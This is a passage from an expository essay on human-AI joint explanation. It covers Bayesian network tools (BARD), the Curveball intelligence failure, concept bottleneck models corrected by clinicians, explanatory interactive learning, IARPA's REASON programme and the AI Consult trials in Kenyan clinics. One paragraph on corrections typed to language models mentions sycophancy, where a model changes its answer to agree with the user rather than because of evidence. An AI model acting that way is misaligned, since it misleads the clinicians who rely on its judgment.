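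*BARD* (Nicholson, Korb and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that helps groups build Bayesian networks without expertise in the method. One of its training problems concerns a swimmer, Sam, who fails a drug test. About 1 per cent of swimmers take the drug, and the test gives a false positive for 2 per cent of clean athletes. The probability that Sam cheated is 32 per cent after one positive sample and 96 per cent after a second. It falls to 49 per cent when Sam is found to be taking a permitted medicine that can also trigger a positive result.

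This is called explaining away. Once one cause accounts for the evidence, the evidence gives less support to the other causes. People find this hard to work out in their heads. In the breathless patient, firm evidence of heart failure would make a lung clot less likely than her breathlessness alone suggests, though it would not rule one out. In the swimmer's case, the two test results are also dependent, because the medicine can spoil both samples. A network can represent this with an arrow from the medicine to each result, whereas someone who simply multiplied the results would be treating them as independent.

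The group works through six steps: exploring the problem, choosing variables, drawing arrows, entering probabilities, trying out scenarios and writing a report. At each step, members must publish their own attempt before seeing anyone else's. They then discuss the attempts anonymously, and a facilitator can combine them. This is a version of the Delphi method, a way of consulting experts that limits the influence of rank and forceful personalities. The software does the arithmetic and generates sentences the group can use in its report, for example on which evidence matters most.

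People therefore specify the network's structure and probabilities, and the software calculates what follows from them. Correct arithmetic cannot make up for a missing arrow or a badly wrong probability. Intelligence analysts, unlike hospitals, rarely have enough past cases to estimate these probabilities.

### The BARD experiments

BARD came out of CREATE, an IARPA programme to improve reasoning through large-scale structured collaboration (IARPA, 2017). IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence community, funded four university teams and planned to test all four systems independently. It ended the test early, with no usable results, because so many of the largely unpaid volunteers dropped out. The evidence on BARD therefore comes from the team that built it.

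Cruz, Connor Desai and colleagues (2020), in *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving*, tested a version without the group features on 59 lay people in a laboratory. About half used the software, and the rest had a blank Word document and general advice on reasoning. Everyone had two and a half hours for each of three invented problems. Two independent raters marked each report against a list of correct answers and of points that a good justification would include.

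People with the software earned 48 per cent of the available points on average, against 32 per cent for the others. On the questions that required a specific answer, the figures were 48 and 20 per cent. The software group also had three and a half hours of training instead of one and a half, so some of the gain may come from the extra training.

In the main experiment, reported in *Individuals vs. BARD* (Korb, Nyberg and colleagues, 2020), 198 people in 25 teams used the full system, while another 58 people worked alone with Google's office software. The solo condition was meant to reflect how American analysts usually work. The people working alone also learned pen-and-paper methods that could, in principle, solve every problem exactly. The table gives average scores over five weeks.

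| Problem | Points available | BARD teams | Individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking and Cancer | 13 | 7.4 | 3.5 |
| Kernel Error, part 1 | 18 | 8.4 | 4.1 |
| Kernel Error, part 2 | 16 | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| Cyberattack, part 1 | 22 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| Cyberattack, part 2 | 16 | 5.4 | 3.0 |

Korb and colleagues express the differences as Glass's Δ, the difference between the average scores divided by the standard deviation among people working alone. Δ was 1.6 for the first problem, 2.2 for the second and 1.4 for the third. For comparison, they cite a meta-analysis in which a one-semester university course using argument maps improved critical thinking by at most about 0.6 standard deviations.

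The gap widened in the second part of Kernel Error, which requires explaining away, but not in the second part of Cyberattack, which requires reasoning about dependent evidence. Even the BARD teams earned only a third of the points on that part of Cyberattack. The scoring partly explains the low marks, because people with a correct answer often leave out parts of the justification that the markers wanted.

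These are large effects, but the experiment compared teams with individuals. A team of five with ordinary software might also have beaten one person. Korb and colleagues think it highly unlikely that such teams would have matched BARD on these problems. The experiment by Cruz and colleagues gives some support to this view, because the software helped people who were working alone. About half the participants in each condition had dropped out by the end. The markers could also recognise BARD's report format, although disguising 30 reports as coming from the other condition made no detectable difference to their scores.

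The more serious limitation for intelligence work is that the problem texts supplied the probabilities. Participants had to find the structure and enter the given numbers, and a Bayesian network helps most with that part of the job. An analyst would also have to estimate how often a clerk like this one lies. The participants were not analysts or clinicians, and the BARD team chose problems that suited its method. The experiments still show that people can learn to build useful networks in a few hours, which was far from obvious because commercial courses take two or three days.

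### When an LLM draws the map

The objection about time is weaker if an LLM draws the map. CISpaces.org, a spin-off of the original tool, used earlier language technology to extract information from Twitter and to turn a finished map into a written report. An LLM can now read a set of reports and propose the claims and the links between them, as in GroundWork, which the expert then corrects.

If an LLM gets each link in a map right 95 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, a map with 20 links will be entirely right only 36 per cent of the time. Some mistakes are harmless, but a missed attack link can change which hypotheses survive. If the model treats the clerk's move in spring as background detail and draws no link from it to the report, the map will show the attack hypothesis as sound. An expert checking the links on the page will not notice the missing one. The average share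 of correct links is therefore a poor measure of such a system, and a better one would be how often its mistakes have this effect. Each link should also point to the sentence it came from, so that experts can check a claim without rereading the whole file.

A complete provenance record is usually too detailed to read. Kalo, Polat and colleagues (2025), in *Co-constructing Explanations for AI Systems using Provenance*, propose an agent that discusses the record with the user. Their prototype uses a chatbot to explain the output of a program that learns to describe a category from examples. The chatbot receives the conversation so far, along with information about the data sources and how another program extracted the examples from them. It answers in as much detail as the user seems to want.

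In one exchange, the program has learned the category "Oscar-winning actor", and a simulated sceptic asks about an actor who won an Oscar for something other than acting. The chatbot answers that the record does not cover this case. This is useful because an LLM without the record might have invented a rule.

In this evaluation, LLMs played users in six roles, such as a business strategist and a domain expert, and another LLM graded the conversations. Across the roles, average scores ranged from 4.2 to 5 out of 5 for correctness and from 3 to 4 for depth. No people took part, so the scores are little evidence of whether the explanations would help anyone. Kalo and colleagues present the work as a vision with a first prototype.

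Their agent explains how a system arrived at an output, not why the output is true. If an analyst asks why a model ranked an exercise first, the agent could say that the model relied on satellite images from six earlier autumns. But the processing record cannot show whether the adversary is copying its own routine. The prototype's user also contributes only questions. For a joint explanation, the analyst would need to be able to add to the record, such as by noting that one of the six images shows a different road.

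### What a record could have shown about Curveball

Curveball was the code name of an Iraqi defector whose fabricated claims about mobile biological weapons laboratories became part of the American case for invading Iraq in 2003. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*, which summarises the findings of a presidential commission, German intelligence controlled him and the CIA never had access to him. The Germans passed his information to the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which sent out almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001.

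A provenance record could have exposed several weaknesses, including that every report came from the same man. Suppose the analysts had put the chance that he was inventing his story at 30 per cent, and assumed that an inventor would claim the laboratories existed whether or not they did. The combined likelihood ratio of his reports could then never exceed 1/0.3, or about 3.3, however many he gave, because an inventor could have supplied them all. Starting from even odds, the probability that the laboratories existed would be at most 77 per cent. If the analysts had instead treated just five of the reports as independent, each doubling the odds, they would have reached 97 per cent.

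The record would also have shown each translation the text had gone through. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA Was Warned About Defector’s Unreliability* cites a Senate report which found that Pentagon officers translated the material back into English and that this caused some misunderstandings. A missing entry for a check on the source might have been even more revealing. OnTheIssues reprints the commission's finding that the Pentagon's human intelligence service did not even attempt to validate his reporting.

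Secretary of State Colin Powell told the United Nations that Iraq had biological weapons. According to the National Security Archive, that claim rested on CIA information that came principally, and indirectly, from Curveball. If each conclusion had been linked to its sources, an official could have checked what other support the claim had. According to a declassified memo in the National Archives, the Pentagon service later recalled all of Curveball's reports after debriefings in which his story seemed well rehearsed. The links would have helped then too, because a recall is of limited use if nobody knows which assessments relied on the reports.

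But a provenance record begins with what the source said, so it cannot show whether he was telling the truth. A perfect record would have reproduced Curveball's lies with the correct dates and translators. CIA analysts believed his technical descriptions were too detailed to be inventions, according to a Washington Post report relayed by Arab News, and a full record would have preserved that detail too. The record would not have given the Americans access to him. German officials had their own doubts, and one who supervised the case called him "not a stable, psychologically stable guy" in the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'*. A record can include such doubts only if the other service agrees to share them.

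It also depends on people recording their doubts. The commission's account suggests that a German representative warned in autumn 2002 that Curveball might be a fabricator. McLaughlin (2005), a former deputy director of the CIA, responded that such a warning should immediately have prompted a formal notice and the withdrawal of some or all of the reporting, and that this did not happen. In CISpaces, a warning on the map would have defeated every conclusion that depended on Curveball being truthful, until someone gave a reason to dismiss the warning.

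Two CIA analysts who questioned Curveball's reliability lost their positions for "causing waves", according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). Anonymous contributions, as in BARD, might make such objections less risky, and so might software that routinely raises critical questions about every source. The studies of CISpaces and BARD did not test either idea in an organisation where analysts could lose their jobs for doubting a source.

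## Experts correcting the model's concepts and explanations

When an analyst removes a false claim from an argument map, the map's conclusion changes but the model that produced the claim does not, so a model that misread one satellite image will misread the next in the same way. Two other designs feed the expert's correction back into the model. In a concept bottleneck model, the expert corrects one finding and the model recalculates the diagnosis for that patient. In explanatory interactive learning, the expert marks where the model relied on the wrong part of the input, and further training makes it rely less on such parts in later cases.

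### From image to findings to diagnosis

An ordinary image classifier goes straight from pixels to a diagnosis. A concept bottleneck model does it in two stages:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

The first stage, $g$, turns the image $x$ into values $\hat{c}$ for a fixed list of named findings, or concepts. The second stage, $f$, calculates the diagnosis $\hat{y}$ from those values alone. The list is the bottleneck, because information from the image is supposed to reach the diagnosis only through it.

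Suppose such a model reads the breathless patient's X-ray. It gives three findings a value between 0 (absent) and 1 (present): an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs, and consolidation, which means that something, usually an infection, has filled the air spaces. To keep the example small, let the second stage choose only between heart failure and pneumonia:

$$\log_2(\text{odds of heart failure}) = 4 \cdot \text{heart} + 2 \cdot \text{fluid} - 2.5 \cdot \text{consolidation} - 1$$

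| | Enlarged heart | Fluid | Consolidation | Probability of heart failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's reading | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 33% |
| After the clinician's correction | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 80% |

The clinician sees that the heart is enlarged and changes the model's value for that concept to 1. This raises the model's odds of heart failure from 1:2 to 4:1. The explanation is now joint because one of its reasons comes from the clinician. The clinician can also vary the value to see how much the diagnosis depends on heart size.

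*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived this older idea for modern neural networks. One of its models graded arthritis in knee X-rays from ten findings, such as bone spurs, and was about as accurate as a standard network. Correcting two findings reduced the model's typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3. In this test, a program made the corrections using values radiologists had recorded earlier, and no clinician took part.

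The effect of corrections depended on how the researchers trained the two stages. If the second stage learned from the true findings, the model improved most when the program corrected all ten, but it was slightly less accurate without corrections. If both stages learned together and training put too little weight on predicting the findings accurately, corrections slightly increased the error.

Simulations of expert corrections are still common. In *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026), a program corrected every wrong finding in cancer images, whereas a clinician would first have to notice which findings were wrong. The corrections raised the model's AUC (the probability that it ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it) by 0.011 for masses, 0.034 for calcifications and 0.139 for lung nodules.

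### When people make the corrections

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, let clinicians correct the model's concepts themselves. Twelve doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten images as melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model showed 22 findings, such as "plaque" and "scale", with a slider for each.

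Seven of the twelve clinicians used the sliders, making 93 changes in all. These changes generally made the findings more accurate, but they did not make the model's diagnoses more accurate, and only 14 altered a diagnosis. Furby and colleagues conclude that the model did not weigh the findings as the clinicians did. If the model gives a finding little weight, a clinician can correctly add it without changing the diagnosis.

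Clinicians who made corrections were right in 78.6 per cent of cases, and those who made none in 78.0 per cent. The model alone was right on 70 per cent of the images. With only twelve participants, the study could have missed a moderate benefit. Everyone had the model, so the study can't show whether the clinicians would have done as well without it. It also did not measure time.

Experts may save time by editing a model's output. In *Anatomy-Change-Aware Bidirectional Selective State-Space Memory for Clinically Deployed Thoracic Radiotherapy Auto-Contouring* (2026), 17 radiation oncologists outlined tumours and organs for radiotherapy, with and without AI-drawn outlines that they could edit. All 17 worked faster and drew more accurate outlines with the AI. But redrawing an outline changes only the output and doesn't make the model recalculate anything, so these results don't show that correcting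 findings would save time.

The largest experiment used lay people. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, asked 363 people to tell fraudulent emails from legitimate ones and 342 others to tell two species of sparrow apart. Each person judged ten items. The model used six findings, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds, and was right on eight of the ten.

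| Measure | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 76% | 73% |
| Accuracy with the model's answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Accuracy with the answer and its findings | 83% | 82% |
| Accuracy with findings that people could change | 83% | 83% |
| How often people changed a wrong finding | 22% | 33% |
| How often people changed a right finding | 9% | 5% |

Letting people change the findings helped almost no more than just showing them. About a third of the people who could make changes never did. In the bird task, people were right 88 per cent of the time when they changed something and 79 per cent when they didn't, but those who made changes may simply have been more attentive. The email task showed no such difference. Bogani and colleagues suggest that corrections help when the task feels hard and the findings are easy to see. It is easier to tell whether a bird's chest has stripes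 than whether an email conveys time pressure.

People changed wrong findings more often than right ones, but a good model has far more right findings to spoil. If $e$ is the share of findings that the model gets wrong, the changes to the emails make the list more accurate only if

$$0.22\,e > 0.09\,(1-e)$$

Changes at these rates improve the model's list only if more than 29 per cent of its findings are wrong, or more than 13 per cent for the birds. The model in the skin study got only about 9 per cent wrong, so such changes would have made its list worse. The calculation underrates the participants, because some of their changes were probably experiments rather than corrections. The clinicians in the skin study did better than these participants.

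A single wrong correction can cause a large error in the model's prediction. Bedside X-rays are usually taken from the front, which makes the heart look larger than it is. If the breathless patient's heart is actually a normal size, the value for an enlarged heart should be 0, and the probability of heart failure is 20 per cent. The clinician's mistaken correction raises that probability to 80 per cent.

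### How a correct change can worsen the diagnosis

Two errors in the list may cancel each other out. Another patient, for example, has heart failure with fluid in the lungs but no enlarged heart or consolidation. The formula should give heart failure a probability of 67 per cent. The model gives the correct value for fluid but wrongly gives the enlarged heart a value of 0.5 and consolidation a value of 0.8. The first error raises the probability and the second lowers it, so the result is still 67 per cent. If the clinician corrects only the value for the enlarged heart, the probability falls to 33 per cent. It returns to 67 per cent once the clinician also corrects the value for consolidation.

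Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, looked for this problem in models that identify bird species from 50 attributes. They trained the models to do well once a user has corrected every attribute. A program made the corrections one at a time, in 512 random orders. In 91.2 per cent of the orders, the model's average loss (a measure of how far its predictions are from the truth) was at some point higher than with no corrections. Adding a training penalty for every correction that raises the loss reduced this to 51.4 per cent.

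The average harm was small even before the penalty. At the worst point, it lowered the probability of the right species by roughly half a per cent of its value. However, an average over thousands of images can hide large changes in a few of them, which matters to a clinician with one patient.

Reducing the harm can also remove the benefit. A model that ignored every correction would never do any harm. Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, therefore separate the two effects:

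$$\text{loss after correction} = \text{loss before} + \text{harm} - \text{useful gain}$$

One study simulated corrections to a model using experts' labels for three collections of breast ultrasound images. Training the model to withstand the worst possible correction, instead of the average one, reduced the harm from corrections but reduced their benefit by more in all 21 comparisons, so the corrected predictions were worse overall. A hospital that chose between the two models by harm alone would have picked the less helpful one.

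### Findings that carry hidden information

A concept's value can also carry information that the concept's name doesn't reveal. Suppose the list of concepts has no entry for a pacemaker, which shows up on an X-ray and makes heart failure more likely. A model whose two stages are trained together might learn to give "enlarged heart" a value of 0.9 in patients with a pacemaker and 0.7 in those without. A clinician would read both values as "yes", but the second stage can treat them differently. If the clinician then confirms the finding by setting it to 1, the information about the pacemaker is lost.

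Researchers call this information leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines leakage about the diagnosis as

$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The model's value for finding $i$, $\hat{C}_i$, carries more information about the diagnosis $Y$ than the true finding $C_i$ does. A value can also leak information about other findings on the list. Some models also have, by design, a channel from the image to the diagnosis that isn't tied to any named finding.

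*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a simple test. The researchers shuffle the findings among the training images, so that the findings are unrelated to the image or the answer, and retrain the model. If the retrained model still classifies accurately, information must be passing through the list of findings in some other way. Their own design passed, but another that uses continuous values leaked information strongly.

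One remedy is to round every value to yes or no before the second stage, which *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls ad hoc. Rounding removes the difference between 0.7 and 0.9, but it also discards real uncertainty. The breathless patient's value for fluid, for example, is 0.5. With her other original values rounded, the probability of heart failure would be 8 per cent if that value were rounded down and 26 per cent if it were rounded up.

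Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is necessary because real lists of findings are almost never complete. With only 22 attributes for 200 bird species, a model without leakage was right 47.6 per cent of the time, compared with 73.3 per cent for one with a large unnamed channel. The second model also responded well to corrections, because its training had rewarded accuracy after a full correction. These results are a good argument against banning leakage outright, but Verghese and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, later proved that his proposed conditions for harmless leakage don't guarantee that corrections help. A clinician who chooses the more accurate kind of model also has to accept that the listed findings are only part of the reason for its diagnosis.

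Long lists create a further difficulty, because correcting one finding may seldom change the diagnosis. In *Interpretable polyp classification via end-to-end Concept Bottleneck Models with vision-language concept alignment*, setting any single finding to zero changed the model's overall score by less than one percentage point. The researchers see this as a sign that the model uses many features together, as endoscopists do.

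### Findings missing from the list

The most useful thing the clinician knows about the breathless patient is that she stopped taking her heart tablets. The model's list of concepts has no entry for this because it covers only what an X-ray can show. *Talking Back*, by Dix, Turchi and colleagues, distinguishes two kinds of new term that an expert might want to add. One kind describes something in the data the model already has, such as an "irregular heart rhythm" that a doctor sees in the same heart trace. The other adds information that was never in the model's input, such as a patient's grey pallor that a doctor notices during an examination.

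Correcting a finding therefore repairs the model's reading of shared evidence, but doesn't add the evidence that only the expert has, which is what makes the expert's contribution most valuable. To account for the missed tablets, it would be better for the clinician to multiply the model's odds by a likelihood ratio than to raise the value for the enlarged heart, which would put a false finding on the record. If missed tablets are three times as common in heart failure as in pneumonia, and are independent of the X-ray findings, odds of 4 to 1 for heart failure become 12 to 1, a probability of 92 per cent.

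Adding a new finding to the list is slower. The first stage must learn to recognise it, which requires experts to label many images, and the second stage must learn how much weight to give it.

### Correcting what the model relies on

Sometimes a model gets the right answer for a bad reason. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) cites a system that had learned to treat asthma as a sign of lower risk in pneumonia patients. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the patients with asthma in the records did well because hospitals had given them better care.

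Ross and colleagues built a plainer case by putting a small grey square in one corner of each image in a set of handwritten digits. In the training images, the shade of the square indicated the digit, but in the test images it was random. A network that scored 96 per cent on tests with ordinary digits learned to rely on the square, and its test accuracy fell to 55 per cent. It scored 99.6 per cent on the training images, so its makers could not have detected the problem from that figure.

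Their remedy is to add a penalty to the loss function, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible:

$$L = L_{\text{answers}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{reasons}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{weights}}$$

- The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers, $L_{\text{answers}} = -\sum_{i,k} t_{ik}\log p_{ik}$. For image $i$, $t_{ik}$ is 1 if $k$ is the correct class and 0 otherwise, and $p_{ik}$ is the probability that the model gives to that class.
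- The second term contains the expert's correction, $L_{\text{reasons}} = \sum_{i,j}\left(m_{ij}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{ij}}\sum_{k}\log p_{ik}\right)^2$. Here $x_{ij}$ is the value of pixel $j$ in image $i$, and $m_{ij}$ is 1 where the expert has marked that pixel as irrelevant and 0 elsewhere. The derivative measures how much the model's output would change if that pixel changed slightly. The model pays a penalty for being sensitive to marked pixels, and $\lambda_1$ sets its size.
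- The third term, $L_{\text{weights}}$, is the sum of the squares of the model's internal weights. Keeping the weights small discourages needlessly complicated rules, and $\lambda_2$ sets how strongly.

In explanatory interactive learning, the model shows its answer and an explanation, often a heat map, and the user corrects either one. In one example, a network relied on a square in the image instead of the digit it was supposed to recognize. Once the square was marked as irrelevant, the network learned to use the digit. In a chest X-ray, an expert could similarly mark a label that one hospital prints on its images. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) developed the method further in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, working with plant scientists on measurements of plants.

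The penalty can make a model ignore a feature, but it can't correct how the model uses it. If an expert marked asthma as irrelevant, the pneumonia system would stop treating it as a sign of lower risk, but it would not learn that asthma is dangerous. The method also requires someone to know what to mark. Ross and colleagues knew because they had planted the grey squares themselves, but a clinician who doesn't notice a misleading label can't mark it.

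In a simpler experiment, researchers needed about 1,000 marked images, 5 per cent of the data, to make a network switch rules, but only 50 when they included those images in every round of training. When nobody knows what to mark, Ross and colleagues train a series of models, penalising each one for relying on features the earlier ones used. An expert can then choose the model with the most sensible reasons.

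Mistakes do more harm in explanatory interactive learning than in a concept bottleneck model. A clinician who wrongly changes a concept bottleneck model's estimate of heart size affects one patient, whereas marking a real sign of disease as irrelevant in explanatory interactive learning trains the model to ignore that sign in every patient. The resulting explanations are also joint only in a loose sense, since the expert shaped the model but contributed nothing about the current patient.

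### Corrections typed to a language model

A clinician can correct an LLM in ordinary words, without being limited to a fixed list of findings. The correction becomes part of the text from which the model generates its next answer, but it doesn't change the model's weights. The answer may change because the correction bears on the diagnosis, or because of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. The model may also give the same diagnosis and only mention the new finding in its wording. An LLM therefore lacks the guarantee of a concept bottleneck model, whose formula always includes the corrected value in the calculation.

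*NeRD* (2026) tested corrections to a model that writes out its reasoning about skin lesions. In 73 cases that the model had misdiagnosed, a program replaced the wrong findings in the text with the right ones, an average of 2.26 per case, and the model then generated a new diagnosis. Overall accuracy rose from 80.76 to 85.82 per cent. It could not have fallen, because the program intervened only where the diagnosis was already wrong.

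Those percentages fit the usual test set for this collection, which has 395 images. If so, correcting the reasons fixed about 20 of the 73 wrong diagnoses and left about 53 wrong. In the remaining cases, the findings may not have settled the diagnosis, or the model may have given them too little weight.

*A two-step concept-based approach for enhanced interpretability and trust* partly restores the guarantee that a diagnosis is based on findings an expert can correct. One model scores the findings in a skin image, and an LLM makes the diagnosis from those findings. If the LLM never receives the image, the list of findings that the clinician edits is its only information about the patient.

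In an ordinary conversation, a clinician could test whether the model responds to evidence by making a correction that shouldn't matter, such as telling it that a breathless patient is left-handed, not right-handed. If the model's estimated probability of heart failure changes as much as it does after a correction to the size of her heart, the model is probably reacting to the contradiction and not to the evidence.

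### What analysts could use

None of these experiments involved intelligence analysts. The email study is closest to a text analyst's work, because senders of fraudulent emails try to deceive the reader. It found no gain from correcting the model. An analyst's findings, such as "the source had direct access", would often be as open to dispute as "time pressure".

An analyst with hundreds of reports would also need to know which findings to check first. *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) tested programs that suggest which findings to check in news articles and customer reviews. For one review, the model had relied on a remark about customer expectations that the review didn't contain, and correcting that one finding fixed the rating. But the suggestions from a simple linear program were worse than picking findings at random.

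For imagery, the earlier evidence table for the convoy could serve as the second stage of a concept bottleneck model, with findings such as tanks, fuel trucks and a field hospital as the concepts. The original evidence, including the absence of a field hospital, put the probability of an attack at 36 per cent. If the analyst spots a hospital under camouflage nets and corrects that finding, the probability rises to 77 per cent. The analyst could see at once how much the result depends on that one finding, although the probabilities in the table would still be estimates.

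The tents may also be decoys. "Field hospital present" would then describe the image correctly, but the second stage would weigh it wrongly. If a hospital were equally likely under all three hypotheses, the probability of an attack would be 53 per cent. To get that result, the analyst must be able to change the weights as well as the findings.

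## One side drafts, the other revises

An expert corrects a concept bottleneck model by changing one value in a list. But most analysts and clinicians write their explanations as intelligence reports or patient notes. An LLM can comment on an expert's draft or write a draft for the expert to revise.

Either the analyst or the model can draft a joint explanation of the convoy. The analyst might draft a report that ranks an exercise as the most likely explanation. The model then finds a local newspaper article about an unusually large fuel contract, and the analyst adds it as evidence for an attack. Or the model might draft the report from the images and the archive, and the analyst adds that the source who confirms the exercise has passed on planted stories.

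### Comments on an analyst's draft

In 2023 IARPA, the agency that funded the work on BARD, invited proposals for REASON, a programme to develop software that comments on draft intelligence reports. Its manager, Steven Rieber, is a former philosophy professor who had trained analysts in structured techniques and found that they rarely had time to use them, according to DefenseScoop's *IARPA to develop novel AI that automatically generates tips*. With the software, an analyst would press a button and get comments at once, much as a grammar checker marks up a page.

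The solicitation, SAM Daily's *Broad Agency Announcement (BAA) for Rapid Explanation, Analysis and Sourcing Online (REASON) Program* (2023), requires the software to find relevant evidence that the draft doesn't cite, including evidence against the draft's conclusion. The software must also identify strengths and weaknesses in the reasoning and turn its findings into comments the analyst can use. In Rieber's example, the analyst lowers the stated confidence after a comment points to an overlooked report that contradicts the draft.

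REASON comments on analysts' drafts instead of writing the reports itself. Rieber told DefenseScoop that software that wrote reports would have to be almost perfect, because a mistake could mislead decision-makers, whereas analysts can discard a bad comment. This argument assumes that analysts can tell bad comments from good ones.

The programme has two phases, of 24 and 18 months. According to IARPA's answers to bidders' questions, an independent team gives every system about 25 problems per task in each round. For the evidence task, a system reads a draft and lists up to eight further items in order of importance. It draws them from a collection that includes at least 25 years of output from at least 20 news organisations. The testers compare this list with the best one they can assemble from their own search and from what all the systems found. Items that repeat a point score lower. For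 the reasoning task, a system names up to eight strengths and weaknesses, and must distinguish good reasoning from writing that is merely polished or persuasive.

Each phase also includes a final exam in which people individually write reports with the software. Raters score the reports on six of the American intelligence community's tradecraft standards: sourcing, uncertainty, assumptions, alternatives, logic and accuracy.

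In the test problems, the systems may cite only items from the collection. One bidder asked whether a system could also suggest uncollected evidence that would strengthen or weaken the report, and IARPA said no. For the convoy, the most useful comment may be to get new images and look for a field hospital, but a system could not suggest that. The systems must also run without outside connections, so a developer could build in an open model but could not send drafts to GPT-4. The testers can retrain the systems on classified material, but the developers then receive only an unclassified summary of the results.

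IARPA's *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023) cites the Curveball case as the kind of failure the programme should help prevent. The programme page, IARPA's *REASON*, gives no results, and none appear to have been published elsewhere. Proposals were due in May 2023, so two full phases could not have ended before November 2026. If the programme kept to its schedule, though, the first phase and its exam with human writers are over.

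### A safety net in Kenyan clinics

Medicine has better evidence on AI as a reviewer. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied the tool AI Consult at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year supervised internship.

Each time the officer leaves an important section of the electronic record, such as the diagnosis, GPT-4o checks the notes. A green tick means it found no problem, and a yellow bell marks advice that the officer can open or ignore. A red alert opens a window that the officer must acknowledge before continuing. The officer can then change or keep the decision.

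Penda arrived at this design by trial and error. In an earlier version, officers had to click a button to get comments, and did so in only about 60 per cent of visits. Penda then considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but comments would have been less useful by then because the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take it back.

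For the study, Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to the tool. The two groups handled 39,849 visits between late January and mid-April 2025. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which visits had involved AI, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. The table shows the results for the main period, which began in March.

| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | 95% confidence interval | Visits needed to avoid one error |
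|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 22% to 41% | 11 |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 1% to 19% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7% to 24% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 7% to 18% | 14 |

These figures imply that the share of visits with a diagnostic error fell from about 35 to 29 per cent, and the share with a treatment error from about 57 to 49 per cent.

It is unclear whether patients benefited. Eight days after the visit, 3.8 per cent of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3 per cent in the other group, a difference that chance could explain. Only about four in ten patients answered the follow-up call. What patients do after a visit is also a poor guide to the quality of care. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9 per cent) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3 per cent), perhaps because they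 got the medicine they wanted.

### How clinicians responded to the alerts

At first, clinicians often did not act on the alerts. AI Consult also ran silently for the group without access, so Korom and colleagues could count the alerts those clinicians would have seen. In the first weeks, 35 to 40 per cent of visits in both groups ended with at least one red alert unresolved. Penda then made the tool faster, had respected colleagues coach the others, and showed clinicians how their own rate compared with their peers'. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell to 20 per cent in the AI group and stayed at about 40 per cent in the other. Before these changes, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were also much smaller, at 6 and 4 per cent, and could have been due to chance.

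In the AI group, the share of visits in which the first check of any section produced a red alert also fell, from 45 to 35 per cent. Korom and colleagues take this as evidence that clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes. The clinicians may also have learned what to write to avoid an alert. Penda was tracking the rates and praising low ones, and a clinician can sometimes clear an alert by changing the note without changing the patient's care. By the end, notes were about 600 characters long in the AI group and 490 in the other group. The physicians on the panel saw only the notes.

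GPT-4.1's ratings of the same kinds of errors showed a larger reduction in treatment errors than the physicians' ratings did, 21.5 per cent compared with 12.7 per cent. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this may be because clinicians had adapted their notes to a similar model. OpenAI, which makes both models, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

A randomised trial at Penda began a few days after the first study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed their patients for 14 days (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). Treatment failed in 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, but the confidence interval runs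 from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher, so the trial does not establish whether patients benefit. According to epocrates, a trial in such a setting would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest benefit.

The notes improved again. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds that experts found the recorded diagnosis appropriate were 74 per cent higher with the tool. The research centre where two of the trial's investigators work announced the results under the title *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (NIHR Birmingham BRC, 2026). But the trial found no clear difference in the use of antibiotics or malaria drugs, or in the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure. Researchers can check these decisions without relying on an overall impression of the note.

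Agweyu and colleagues also had experts review 1,000 red alerts. The experts judged 92 per cent of the model's comments mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4 per cent at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5 per cent of cases, partly in 57.3 per cent and not at all in 23.2 per cent. The experts thought the officer's response was unjustified in 72 per cent of cases. Some officers may have had good reasons they did not write down, but these figures suggest that much good advice went unused.

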